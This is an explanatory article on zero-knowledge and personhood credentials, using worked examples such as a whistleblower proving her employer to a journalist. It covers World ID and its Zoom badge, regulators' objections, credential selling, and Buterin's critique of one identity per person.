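# Zero-knowledge credentials for showing that an online sender is a real, employed person

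## What a zero-knowledge credential is and what it can say about a sender

A zero-knowledge credential is a digital document that lets a person prove one fact about themselves, such as their citizenship or their employer, while keeping their name and everything else private. An organisation that knows the person, such as a passport office or a company, signs a set of facts about them. The person stores the signed facts on a phone or computer and uses them to compute a short proof when someone asks for one. Cryptographers have worked on such credentials since the 1980s, chiefly to stop organisations from tracking people. Generative AI has added another use, because recipients can no longer judge much about a stranger from their writing.

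Suppose Alice works at Contoso, an invented company, and writes to a journalist who does not know her. She alleges that Contoso falsified safety tests, and she withholds her name because she would lose her job. The journalist has a few paragraphs of text, all of which a language model could have written. Software for detecting machine-written text is wrong too often to settle whether a person wrote a particular letter.

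Such mistakes matter less across a large body of mail, because researchers can measure and allow for them. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) ran three detectors over hundreds of thousands of malicious emails caught by the security firm Barracuda. They first calibrated the detectors on mail from before ChatGPT's release, when almost nobody could have used a model to write it. By their conservative estimate, language models wrote at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise attacks (fraud in which the sender poses as a colleague or supplier) as of April 2025.

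Tailoring a message to its reader has also become cheap. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent test emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Their software searched the web for each address, used one model to summarise what it found about the owner, and used another to write a tailored message. Each email cost roughly $0.03, and about 10.0% of recipients clicked the link, compared with 3.9% for generic phishing. Messages that people personalised by hand had a click rate of 24.2%. But the team used only open models on its own machines, with little tuning, and regards its result as a lower bound.

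A case very like Alice's came up in January 2026. A Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer at a food delivery company accused it of cheating its drivers, and a screenshot of the post drew more than 36 million views on X. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how the journalist Casey Newton asked the supposed engineer for proof of employment. The source sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name blurred out, then an 18-page technical report, which Newton at first believed. The badge exposed the hoax because Google's Gemini had generated it, and Gemini can detect the watermark that Google puts in its images. A forger using a different image tool would have passed that test. The chief executive of DoorDash and an executive at Uber both denied the story on the record, according to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026).

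A badge with the name blurred out is a sensible thing to ask for, because it shows who the employer is without identifying the person. But the journalist needed a version that an image generator could not produce, and didn't have one.

### Six claims about a sender

"Is this sender real?" bundles together several claims, and different bodies are in a position to vouch for each.

1. The sender is a person. The 2024 proposal for personhood credentials concerns this claim. A hoaxer is a person too, so the claim helps against automated floods of mail and hardly at all against one liar.
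2. The sender is a citizen of a particular country. A passport office can vouch for that, but it has no idea where the citizen works.
3. The sender is an employee of a particular company. Companies hire foreigners, so employment does not establish citizenship. They also open accounts for contractors, shared mailboxes and software, so a proof that rests on a company account may not even establish that there is one person behind it.
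4. The sender is still an employee. A signature that Contoso made in March remains mathematically valid in June, whether or not Alice left in April.
5. The sender is answerable for abuse. A current employee whom nobody can identify could send the same false story to fifty newspapers, or threaten a reporter every day, and lose nothing by it.
6. The sender wrote the text. Alice can paste in a chatbot's output and attach a perfectly good proof of employment.

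In practice, these failures occur separately. Waugh (2026), in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*, reports that Qwoted, which connects journalists with experts, banned hundreds of agencies, executives and "experts". Some appeared not to exist, some used AI to write, and some gave opinions outside their field. A proof of personhood would have detected only those who did not exist.

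All six claims can be true even if the letter is false. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin, 2023) separates the context of a message (who sent it, why, where, when and how) from its content. Credentials supply part of the context, mostly the "who", so the journalist still has to find out whether Contoso falsified its tests.

### Issuer, holder and verifier

A credential involves three parties. The issuer, here Contoso, signs it. The holder, Alice, keeps it and uses it to make proofs. The verifier, the journalist, checks a proof. Each time Alice uses the credential, she makes a new proof for one verifier, which is called a presentation.

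Contoso's signature makes the credential hard to forge. In a digital signature scheme, Contoso keeps a signing key secret and publishes a matching verification key. It uses the signing key to compute, for any piece of data, a number that anyone can check against the data and the verification key. Slamanig (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Authentication*, gives the usual security requirement: someone who has collected signatures on any number of messages of their choosing still cannot produce a valid signature on a new message. So a forger who has seen a thousand Contoso credentials cannot make a new one. The signature does not guarantee that the facts in the credential are true, because Contoso will sign a false name if its personnel office believed it.

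Alice's credential might hold her name, employer, department, start date and nationality. Selective disclosure lets her reveal some of these fields and hide the rest. How well this protects her depends on the anonymity set, the group of people who could have made the same proof. If Contoso has 40,000 employees, proving only that she works there leaves her among 40,000 people. If she also reveals that she has worked in valve testing since 2019, she may be one of three. Cryptography can't prevent this, because the facts she chose to reveal are what narrow the group. The proof also doesn't hide her internet address or the email account she writes from, so she has to deal with those by other means.

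Credentials also need protection against copying and a way to be cancelled, which paper documents mostly have already. Alice could send a copy of her credential to a friend. Device binding makes the copy useless by tying the credential to a key locked inside one phone or chip, although, as Slamanig points out, she can still lend the friend her phone. Revocation makes a credential stop working before its expiry date. A company can revoke a paper badge by taking it back. The obvious way to revoke a digital credential is to publish the serial numbers of cancelled ones, but a holder who shows a serial number each time is no longer anonymous.

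### How a signature identifies its holder

Even a credential with no serial number and nearly every field hidden can let others track its holder. The standard for mobile driving licences uses a method that allows this, and an early design for the European Union's digital identity wallet used the same method.

For each field *a*, the issuer picks a long random number *r*, called a salt, and computes the hash *h* = H(*a*, *r*). The hash function H turns any input into a short, fixed-length fingerprint from which nobody can work back to the input. The salt stops a verifier from hashing every plausible department name and looking for a match. The issuer then signs the list of hashes. To reveal her employer, Alice sends the signature, the list of hashes, and the value and salt for the employer field. She doesn't send the values or salts for the other fields, so those stay hidden. The journalist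 recomputes the employer hash, finds it in the list and checks the signature.

But the signature and the list of hashes are the same every time. Suppose Alice uses the credential to write to two newspapers, and later to log in to a shop that has her name and address. If the three compare records, the matching signature shows that they dealt with the same person, and the shop can supply her name. Contoso, the party a whistleblower has most to fear from, can identify her even more easily. It made the signature, so it can look her up in its own files if it ever obtains a copy of what she sent the journalist.

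Unlinkability means that two presentations cannot be recognised as coming from the same holder, and it fails here. Slamanig distinguishes unlinkability towards verifiers, towards the issuer, and towards the two in collusion. Giving Alice many credentials, each with fresh salts and its own signature, can partly remedy the problem. If she uses each credential only once, verifiers see no repeated salt or signature that would link her presentations. But Contoso, the issuer, still recognises each signature it made, so it can still expose her by colluding with a verifier.

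The full remedy is for Alice to prove that she has a valid Contoso signature on a set of fields in which the employer is Contoso, without ever showing the signature. She can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The proof must also be sound, meaning that nobody can get a checker to accept a proof of a false statement.

### A zero-knowledge proof by hand

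A person can prove that they hold a secret without revealing any of it, though it isn't obvious how. *Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards* (Schnorr, 1991) describes a scheme for this that was designed for chips with little computing power and is simple enough to try with small numbers.

All the arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that one divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. The powers of 2 are then 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1, after which they repeat, so 2 has order 11 and exponents count modulo 11. Alice's secret is x = 7, and her public key is y = 2^7 mod 23 = 128 mod 23 = 13. Computing 13 from 7 is easy, and with only eleven possible exponents, anyone can recover 7 from 13 by trying them. The scheme's security depends on the assumption that recovering the secret is infeasible when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

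Alice wants to convince the journalist that she knows the x behind y = 13. The Security Protocols Open Repository's *Schnorr's Protocol* sets the exchange out in three messages:

1. Alice picks a random number r = 4 and sends t = 2^4 = 16.
2. The journalist picks a random challenge c = 3 and sends it.
3. Alice sends the response s = r + c·x = 4 + 3·7 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11.

The journalist checks whether 2^s equals t·y^c, using remainders after division by 23. The left side is 2^3 = 8. On the right, 13^3 leaves 12, and 16·12 = 192 leaves 8. The two sides always match if Alice is honest, because 2^(r + cx) equals 2^r·(2^x)^c.

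Why should this convince anyone? Suppose the journalist had sent c = 5 instead. Alice would have answered 4 + 35 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11. Put the two possible answers side by side: the responses differ by 3 and the challenges by 2, so 2x = 3 modulo 11, and x = 7. Anyone able to answer two different challenges for the same t could therefore work out x. An impostor who does not know x can be ready for one challenge at most, and has a chance of 1 in 11 that the journalist picks it. Real systems use so many possible challenges that the chance is negligible. (The same calculation shows why Alice needs a fresh r every time. If she reuses one, whoever sees both responses can compute her secret.)

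The journalist learns nothing about Alice's secret, 7, from the record of their conversation, because anyone can write such a record without knowing the secret. Someone who has never met Alice can pick the challenge 3 and the response 3 first, then solve for the t that makes the check work. That t is 8 divided by 12, which modulo 23 is 8·2 = 16. The result is 16, 3, 3, the same record the real conversation produced. The real conversation persuaded the journalist because Alice committed to 16 before she knew the challenge. This argument assumes that the journalist chooses challenges at random.

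On its own this would not hide Alice, because her public key, y = 13, identifies her as well as a serial number would. A zero-knowledge credential hides the public key too. In one family of designs, Alice follows the same kind of steps with more secrets and a longer equation, and shows that she knows a Contoso signature on certain fields. The best-known design in this family uses BBS signatures, named after Boneh, Boyen and Shacham. In the other family, she uses a zk-SNARK, a general-purpose proof system that can prove that a whole computation gave the stated result. Here the computation is an ordinary signature check.

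### Tying the proof to one text

The exchange so far requires the journalist to be online, and it isn't tied to Alice's letter. Alice can solve both problems by computing the challenge herself as c = H(t, message), the hash of t together with the message, which is her letter. She cannot choose a convenient challenge, because she has to fix t and the letter before she can compute the hash. She then works out s as before and attaches t and s to the letter. The journalist recomputes the hash and runs the same check.

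Suppose the hash for her letter is 3 and the proof is t = 16, s = 3. Somebody intercepts the letter and changes "valves" to "brakes", which changes the hash to 5. The left side of the check is still 8, but the right side is now 16·13^5 = 16·4 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, so the proof fails. To fix the proof, the interceptor needs the response to challenge 5, and computing that requires Alice's x. With only eleven possible challenges, a forger could reword the letter until its hash fit the proof, which is another reason real challenges are so large.

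*Schnorr NIZK Proof* (Hao, 2017) specifies this non-interactive version and calls the step the Fiat–Shamir transformation. Its security depends on the hash function behaving, for practical purposes, like a random one. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2025), a draft standard, also hashes the statement being proved and a description of the occasion, such as a web address or a time. If Alice includes the newspaper's address, the journalist cannot pass her proof off as one made for another newspaper that requires its own address in the hash.

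A hashed challenge is convenient, but it also makes the proof persuasive to everyone who checks it. The journalist's record of a live exchange would persuade no third party, because anyone could have invented it. The IRTF, the internet research body that published the draft, warns in another version that proofs with a hashed challenge offer no deniability. The journalist can show Alice's proof to an editor, but if a copy leaked, Contoso could use it to confirm that one of its employees stood behind the letter, though not which one.

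The binding shows only that someone with the secret applied it to this exact text. It doesn't prove that they wrote the text, since Alice could do the same with a letter written by a chatbot.

### Pseudonyms for repeat dealings

Perfect unlinkability also means that if Alice writes again next week, the journalist cannot tell whether the message is from the same source or a different Contoso employee, and cannot block a source who becomes abusive. A service-specific pseudonym, which cryptographers often call a nullifier, avoids both problems. It is a code derived from the holder's secret and the service's name. It stays the same within that service but cannot be linked to the holder's codes elsewhere.

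We can make such a code with the numbers from the Schnorr example. Suppose the first newspaper's name hashes to 3 and the second's to 12. Alice raises each number to the power of her secret, 7, and takes the remainder after dividing by 23. 3^7 leaves 2 and 12^7 leaves 16, so her code is always 2 at the first newspaper and 16 at the second. She also proves in zero knowledge that the exponent is the secret inside her credential. Otherwise, she could make up a new code whenever the journalist blocked the old one. With numbers of realistic size, the two newspapers have no feasible way to tell that her two codes share an exponent.

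If Contoso knew Alice's secret, the 7, it could identify her by computing the first newspaper's code for each of its employees and waiting for a match. Designs of this kind therefore let Alice choose the secret herself and have Contoso sign it without seeing it, which Slamanig calls blind issuing.

### Where the idea came from

The American cryptographer David Chaum proposed anonymous credentials in 1985, and *Revisiting Keyed-Verification Anonymous Credentials* (Orrù, 2024) traces their development since then. In Chaum's proposal, each organisation would know a person by a different pseudonym, and organisations that pooled their records would still be unable to link the pseudonyms. In the 1990s, Stefan Brands produced a practical design that became Microsoft's U-Prove, but each credential could be used only once without its uses becoming linkable. In 2001, Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya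 introduced signatures that a holder could repeatedly prove they possessed without showing them. IBM built its Idemix system on their work.

In 1991 Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced a related idea, group signatures, which let any member of a group sign on its behalf. A verifier can tell that a member signed, but not which one. In a dispute, a designated authority can open the signature and name the signer. This helps the group deal with abuse, but if Contoso is the authority, it can identify Alice from her signature.

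Ring signatures, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman published in 2001, work without the authority. The signer collects other people's public keys, without asking them, and signs as an unnamed member of the set. The paper, *How to Leak a Secret*, uses the example of a cabinet member who wants to pass a story to a journalist.

One can build such a signature by choosing a challenge first (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman used different mathematics). Suppose Alice's colleague Bob has the public key 6. Alice does not know Bob's secret, so she fakes his half by picking the challenge 5 and the response 4 and solving for the commitment t, which is 8. For her own half she commits honestly to 16. She then hashes both commitments with her letter. Suppose the hash is 8. The two challenges must add up to the hash, so hers must be 8 − 5 = 3, and she answers it with 3, as before. The journalist checks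 that 2^3 = 16·13^3, that 2^4 = 8·6^5 and that 3 + 5 = 8. All three hold, and the journalist cannot tell from the numbers which half Alice faked. For Alice to use this method, Contoso's employees would all need public keys that the journalist could find and knew to be theirs, and very few companies publish such a list.

Slamanig notes that the Signal messenger uses anonymous credentials for private groups, and that the security chips in most modern computers contain a related technology, which lets a chip show it is genuine without identifying itself. Still, uptake has been poor for a forty-year-old idea. Rosenberg (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation*, attributes this partly to how cryptographers built the older schemes. Each scheme fitted a particular notion of identity, and experts had to redesign it to change what a holder could prove.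 Issuers also had to adopt special signatures that their hardware often did not support.

General-purpose proofs remove much of that obstacle, because they work on signatures that organisations already make for other reasons. Passports contain one. When Alice logs in with a work account, the sign-in service, often Google's or Microsoft's, issues a signed record called a JSON Web Token (JWT). When she sends an email, Contoso's mail server adds a DKIM signature so that others can check the sending domain. Alice may therefore already have what she needs to make a zero-knowledge credential, even if nobody at Contoso has heard of such credentials.

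## Personhood credentials and World ID: proving there is one real person

A personhood credential lets someone show an online service that they are a real person and do not already have an account there, without giving a name. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, argued that governments and other bodies should issue them. The 32 authors, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford, MIT and about twenty other organisations, were chiefly worried about scale, because one operator with a language model can run thousands of accounts that look like different people. In 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public about repealing its net neutrality rules, cruder bots sent it nearly 18 million comments.

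Websites try to limit how many accounts one person can open, but the usual methods work badly. AI can solve CAPTCHA puzzles. Phone numbers and email addresses are easy to get in bulk, and people can get around credit card checks with virtual cards. A selfie with a driving licence reveals far more than the site needs, and an image generator can fake one. Sites need something that everyone can get, but only in small numbers.

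### One credential per person, and a different pseudonym everywhere

Adler and colleagues define a personhood credential by two requirements. First, the issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential and takes some precaution against theft and transfer, such as an expiry date or a periodic recheck. Second, the holder uses a different pseudonym with each service, so that nobody can trace their activity across services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

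Each requirement depends on the other. Someone who could collect a thousand credentials could have a thousand pseudonyms at the same service. If the credential produced no stable pseudonym, one person could use it to sign up a thousand times, and the service could not tell without finding out who they were.

Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but the authors want several issuers, so a person could hold a handful. A single issuer could decide who takes part in online life, while unlimited credentials would do nothing to stop fake accounts. A state could issue a credential to everybody with a tax number, or build on digital driving licences. Other issuers could rely on biometrics, or on a social graph, in which existing members vouch for new ones. The authors do not endorse any particular design, but they exclude some existing systems. Estonia's national identity card, for instance,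 uses strong cryptography but was not designed to hide which cardholder is acting.

"Personhood credentials" names four risks. Services that require a credential could shut out people who cannot get one. People may speak less freely if they doubt that the credentials are private. Issuers and large services could gain too much power over everyone else. And any party in the system can make mistakes or come under attack.

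### Enrolment, first use and a ban

Suppose that Bob, Alice's colleague at Contoso, applies to a tax office that issues personhood credentials. The arithmetic is again modulo 23.

1. Bob shows his passport at the counter. The clerk sees that the office has never given him a credential, and records that he is getting one now.
2. Bob's phone picks a secret, 9, and the office signs it without seeing it.
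3. Bob signs up to a newspaper's tip line. The newspaper's name hashes to 3, and 3^9 leaves 18, so his pseudonym there is 18. His phone proves in zero knowledge that the exponent is the secret in a credential from the tax office. The newspaper checks that it has no account under 18 and opens one.
4. Bob threatens a reporter, and the newspaper blocks 18. He comes back with a new email address and a new internet address, but his secret is still 9, so his code is still 18.
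5. He asks the tax office for a second credential. The clerk finds his name in the records and refuses.

Bob can still get a credential from another issuer, so if the newspaper accepts credentials from four issuers, it may have to ban him four times. That is still far fewer than the thousands of bans it might otherwise need.

Expiry dates complicate the last step. If Bob's renewed credential contains a new secret, his code changes, and every ban on him ends when his old credential expires. The issuer can prevent this by making him prove that the new credential contains the old secret. But if Bob says he lost his phone, and the secret with it, he can't give that proof. The issuer must then either refuse a replacement, which is hard on people who really did lose their phones, or issue one with a new secret, which frees Bob from his bans. Adler and colleagues note that short expiry dates do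 help privacy, because the issuer can let a stolen credential lapse instead of finding and revoking it, and so can keep less information about who holds which credential.

### Whether AI can get a credential

The proposal relies on AI being unable to pass as a person in the physical world or break modern cryptography, as was the case in 2024. The second assumption looks less secure now, since Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though neither company named the algorithms. Anyone who could forge an issuer's signature could make credentials for people who do not exist, even if the issuer's clerks checked every applicant carefully.

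The physical half still holds in the narrow sense that a language model cannot appear in person, but enrolment need not happen in person. Adler and colleagues would let an issuer accept a passport as evidence that its owner once went through the in-person steps to get it. If the issuer inspects the passport remotely, the credential is only as reliable as that inspection, and they also warn that AI can fake the selfies many remote checks depend on. An operator could also pay people to enrol. The paper's more modest claim, that bad actors would find it difficult to get many credentials, has held up better than its diagram of what AI cannot do.

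The credential also doesn't show that a person is at the keyboard. The authors concede that someone could verify a dating profile and then hand it to an AI to run a romance scam. Their aim is to limit the scammer to one profile instead of hundreds. They also count delegation as a benefit, since a person could vouch for an AI assistant so that a website knows somebody accountable is behind it. If Alice attached a proof of personhood to her letter, the journalist would learn that a person had enrolled at some point, and that somebody or something with access to that person's secret had made the proof.

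### What people wanted from an issuer

A personhood credential is useful only if ordinary people are willing to get one. For *Personhood Credentials*, Ide and Sharma (2025) first compared 15 existing systems, from World ID to Estonia's identity card, reading user reviews and trying to sign up where they could. In October 2024 they interviewed 23 people online in the United States and Europe, and asked them to think aloud while sketching a system they would be willing to use.

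The participants were wary, partly because they could not tell what risks a new technology carried. Their willingness to enrol depended on what data the issuer wanted and what the credential was for, with finance, health and government services requiring different standards. They often thought face recognition was more robust than fingerprints. They wanted credentials to expire and wanted periodic biometric checks that the right person was still using them, which would make credentials harder to pass on. They also wanted governments to supervise the issuers.

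Some of this conflicts with the original proposal. A periodic face check requires someone to store a record of the face for comparison, but Adler and colleagues want issuers to store as little as possible. Government supervision may reassure some people and alarm others, and 23 interviews are too few to show which reaction is more common. Even if the 23 interviewees had been a random sample and had split evenly on a question, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. Interviews are good for learning people's reasons, but they don't reliably predict what people will do when a service they want requires a credential.

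### How World ID enrols a person

The best-known working system is World ID, from World (formerly Worldcoin), a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded and the company Tools for Humanity builds. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wrote in June 2025 that World ID had recently passed 10 million users. His essay, *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), is also the best-known criticism of such systems. In April 2026 World said people had used a World ID more than 450 million times, though a small number of frequent users can account for many of those uses. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that same month that the project had struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up.

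People enrol at an Orb, a metal sphere that photographs their face and irises. A signed copy of the face image goes to the person's phone. The system turns the iris image into an iris code, a string of bits that describes its pattern. Two codes from the same eye differ in relatively few bits, so the system compares the new code with those of everyone already enrolled and refuses the newcomer if one is too close.

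This duplicate check is harder than unlocking a phone with a face, because World has to compare each new person with millions of others, while the phone makes only one comparison. If the comparison mistook two strangers for the same person once in a billion times (an invented figure), somebody joining 10 million others would still have about a 1% chance of being wrongly refused. World could demand a closer match before refusing anyone, but then more people could enrol twice.

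The check also requires a store of iris codes, which would be an attractive target for thieves. The Worldcoin Foundation therefore moved the codes into a system of secure multi-party computation, in which several operators each hold a meaningless share of the data and compute on it jointly. For example, to store the number 5 modulo 23, one operator could hold the share 18 and the other the share 10, which add up to 28, or 5 modulo 23. Neither share alone reveals anything about the 5. To triple the stored number, each operator multiplies its own share by 3, giving 8 and 7 modulo 23, which add up to the correct answer, 15. Comparing two hidden iris codes takes many such steps and some extra messages between the operators. If enough operators colluded, they could reassemble the codes, so the system spreads trust among them but doesn't remove the need for it.

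After enrollment, the person's phone holds a secret *s*, and a public registry contains its hash, H(*s*). To sign in to an app, the phone computes H(*s*, app name), which serves as the person's pseudonym, and proves in zero knowledge that this pseudonym comes from the same *s* as one of the hashes in the registry. Buterin adds that World ID includes a session identifier in the hash, so that a person's separate actions within one app need not be linkable either. For bans to last, an app has to keep that identifier the same for every registration. Otherwise, a banned user can register again under a new pseudonym.

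The phone can prove that a hash is in a list of 10 million without revealing which entry it is. A common method uses a Merkle tree. The registry hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. Ten million entries take 24 rounds, because 2^24 is about 16.8 million. To connect one entry to the root, the phone needs only the 24 neighbouring hashes on the path between them, which it uses as private inputs to the proof. The verifier sees only the root and the pseudonym, so the anonymity set is everyone in the registry.

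### The badge on a Zoom call

World ID for Zoom became available to all of Zoom's business customers in October 2026. It addresses the threat of deepfake impersonation on video calls. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a call on which every other participant was a deepfake. Zoom (2026), announcing the partnership in April, described a check that compares three images of a participant: the face photograph from the Orb, a live selfie taken in World's app, and a frame of the video that others on the call see. If all three match, a badge appears on the participant's video tile. Zoom receives no personal data, and a host can keep people in a waiting room until they pass.

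Matching the video frame to the Orb's photograph would have made the Arup fraud harder. A criminal using a fake of the finance director's face could enrol at an Orb, but the Orb would photograph the criminal's own face, which would not match the fake in the video. The victim would still have had to notice that the badge was missing and refuse to pay. World specifies that the check covers only video, so the badge does not show that the voice is real.

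The time between the check and the call weakens it further. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that a Zoom account keeps its badge for 24 hours after a check by default, and that employers can extend this to 30 days. A badge on an afternoon call may therefore rest on a selfie taken that morning or, if the employer has extended the period, three weeks earlier. If someone else got into the account in the meantime, the badge could still be there unless the host asked for a fresh check.

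The badge does not show who employs the speaker. Zoom says the check confirms that the participant is human and matches their enrolment, but they enrolled at an Orb, which has no access to Contoso's personnel records. The three-way match would not stop a stranger with a genuine World ID from typing "Finance Director, Contoso" under their own face. A colleague who knew the finance director would notice, but a journalist or a new supplier might not. If the speaker joins from an account that Contoso manages, the account is some evidence that they work there, but the badge does not strengthen that evidence.

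The badge also doesn't help an anonymous source, because it requires them to show their face. World ID's cryptography can hide a person among millions, but the Zoom product uses the same enrolment for nearly the opposite purpose.

It is too early to tell whether businesses want this. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it* quotes the chief executive of the security firm GetReal, who called the badge "a blue checkmark for your face". World named no bank as a customer at the October launch. Its first partners include Bain Capital and Pantera Capital, and Torpey points out that Pantera and Bain Capital's crypto arm had bought WLD, the project's cryptocurrency.

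### What regulators objected to

World gives WLD tokens to people who enrol, and several authorities have concluded that the payment undermined their consent. Torpey reports that in May 2025 Kenya's High Court found that the project had used tokens to induce people to consent, and the court ordered it to erase their biometric data. The Philippine privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order on similar grounds in October 2025. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had objected to the collection itself in May 2024, calling the face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive", and ordered the project to stop scanning.

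In Europe, according to The Next Web (2026), Bavaria's data regulator ordered the deletion of iris data in December 2024, and Spain's issued a formal warning in February 2026 over breaches of European data protection law and inadequate risk assessments.

These decisions mostly concern what happens at the Orb. Zero-knowledge proofs protect people later, when they use a World ID, so even a flawless proof system would not have resolved the Kenyan court's objections. The Zoom product may raise the question of consent again, because World offers to install Orbs in its clients' offices. An employee whose boss would like them to scan their irises may find it harder to refuse than a passer-by offered tokens.

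### Selling and lending

The duplicate check ensures that each person gets only one credential, but that person can still sell it by handing over the phone or the secret. They can also lend it by keeping the secret and making a proof whenever a customer asks. Lending is harder to detect because every proof comes from the rightful holder's device.

Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service lets one credential verify many accounts. People would verify themselves and then pass the account to a bot, much as workers today solve CAPTCHAs for bots for a fraction of a cent each. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the existing trade in fake accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022, so the size of the market is very uncertain.

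A limit of one account per service makes farming more expensive but doesn't stop it. A farm that recruits 500 people can have 500 accounts on each service, or 50,000 across a hundred services. If one service bans an account, the unlinkability that protects Alice from Contoso also prevents the other ninety-nine from recognising the same holder, so the services can't share a blocklist.

World's payments may make it easier to find people who will sell their World IDs. Someone who went to the Orb for the tokens may have no use for the ID, and so little reason to refuse an offer. If a large share of users signed up for the money, as the Kenyan and Philippine decisions suggest, a buyer would not have to pay much.

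World's main defence is the selfie check, Face Auth, which it first piloted in September 2024. The phone compares a live selfie with the signed photograph from the Orb, so a buyer with a different face fails. A lender can still take the selfie and then hand over the session. The lender must return to the phone for each further check, which takes time and is presumably why the people Ide and Sharma interviewed wanted periodic checks. The Zoom match is stricter than an ordinary selfie check because the enrolled face must also appear on the call, at least at the moment of checking.

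Binding a World ID to one device used to make it harder to sell. According to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*, the April 2026 version replaced the device-bound credential with an account that works on several devices. This helps honest users who change phones, but a buyer may no longer need the seller's phone, and preventing sales now depends more on the face check. The new version also lets people replace their keys and recover a lost account, which may deter some buyers because a seller could take the account back after being paid.

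### Buterin's objection to one identity per person

Buterin supports zero-knowledge proofs and thinks they solve serious problems. But he objects to limiting each person to one identity, whether the system checks irises or passports.

In his view, the rule would leave people with less pseudonymity than they have now. An ordinary person can open about five Google accounts, and many people keep one social media account under their own name and another that their family and employer do not know about. Under a one-per-person system, the social network would probably allow each person only one account, because that is easiest. Although the network still would not know anyone's legal name, a user who wanted to post under their own name would use up their only account and could not also post anonymously.

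It would also make coercion more effective. Anyone who obtains a person's secret *s* can compute H(*s*, app name) for every app and find all of that person's accounts. A government could force people to hand over the secret, and an employer could make disclosure a condition of the job. Buterin notes that the United States has begun requiring visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. Today a person under pressure can show one account and keep quiet about the others, but this would no longer work if everyone knew that each person had exactly one account per app.

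If the newspaper accepts only World ID and Contoso tells all its staff to reveal their pseudonyms there, Alice has to expose herself or refuse, and refusing may be enough to make her a suspect. Buterin describes a partial defence in which the phone and the service compute the pseudonym together, so a user cannot prove which pseudonym is theirs without the service's help. But this requires the service to be online and cooperative, and it only makes the demand harder to enforce.

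His last complaint is about errors in identification. Passports exclude stateless people and give dual citizens two identities. An injury can make an eye unreadable to a scanner, and a hostile intelligence agency could print passports for millions of people who do not exist. These errors do the most damage when a system allows each person exactly one identity, and a zero-knowledge proof does not fix them.

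### An identity that gets more expensive

If one identity per person is too few, Buterin thinks charging a flat fee for each additional one would also fail, because rich users could buy as much influence as they like. He gives Twitter's $8 monthly checkmark as an example of a price too low to deter abuse. He bases his own pricing rule on an argument about voting. Suppose one user has ten times another's resources and so gets ten times as many votes. Each vote is also worth ten times as much to them, because they have ten times as much at stake, so their votes together are worth a hundred times as much. He concludes that if N identities bring N² power, they should cost N².

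If the total price of a person's identities in dollars is the square of their number, one identity costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100. The second therefore adds $3 and the tenth adds $19. A thousand people with one identity each pay $1,000 in total, while one person with a thousand pays $1 million. This pricing keeps a spare pseudonym affordable but makes thousands of identities prohibitively expensive. However, to charge $19 for your tenth identity, the collector has to know that it is your tenth, which is the kind of information you were trying to hide.

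Buterin accepts that this is hard to build and proposes an approximation he calls pluralistic identity, in which no single issuer dominates. In the explicit version, members of a community vouch for each other, as in the existing project Circles. The other version is roughly what we have already, where services accept a passport, a Google account, a phone number or something else. Most people have some of these and can get another with some effort, but each additional one is harder to get than the last. A person with an unreadable iris can use a passport instead. Someone who demands to see "all" of a person's identities can't be sure they have seen them all.

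He wants this margin to be generous because people who use pseudonyms can still be identified. Picking one person out of the world's population takes only about 33 bits of information, since 2^33 is roughly 8.6 billion, and AI tools can collect those bits from word choice, posting times and favourite subjects. Alice is easier to identify than most people because proving that she is one of Contoso's 40,000 employees reveals nearly 18 of the 33 bits, which leaves only about 15 to be collected from her writing.

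### Replies and attempts to build it

Adler and colleagues anticipated part of this. They too reject a world with a single issuer, and they note that a service could let each credential open three accounts that nobody can link to one another, which would give people room for a pseudonym. Buterin argues that any known number is dangerous, because if everyone has five identities, a coercer will ask for all five. They therefore disagree over whether the limit should be firm and public. A firm limit would let a website calculate how many fake accounts one person can run, but it would also let a coercer work out how many to demand.

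In *ZK Won't Save Us*, McMullen agrees with Buterin that digital identity must stay plural. McMullen is co-founder and chief executive of Billions.Network, which has an interest in the outcome, so the endorsement carries limited weight.

*Cryptographic Personas* (Thomas, Kempinski and colleagues, 2025) describes a technical remedy for the loss of pseudonyms. Members of a community can create new, unlinkable personas at will, and the service can still penalise a member who breaks its rules without learning who they are. In the simple scheme, by contrast, a service needs a stable pseudonym to ban someone. Services would have to choose to adopt the new system, however, and Buterin predicted that they would choose whatever suited their own interests.

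IPTF, an Ethereum privacy project, has built a working prototype of plural identity. A person enrols with a passport, a national identity card, an email account or another source, and puts down a refundable deposit of 0.1 ether, Ethereum's currency. The enrolment becomes an entry in a public Merkle tree, and the holder can then make proofs even if the original issuer shuts down or turns hostile.

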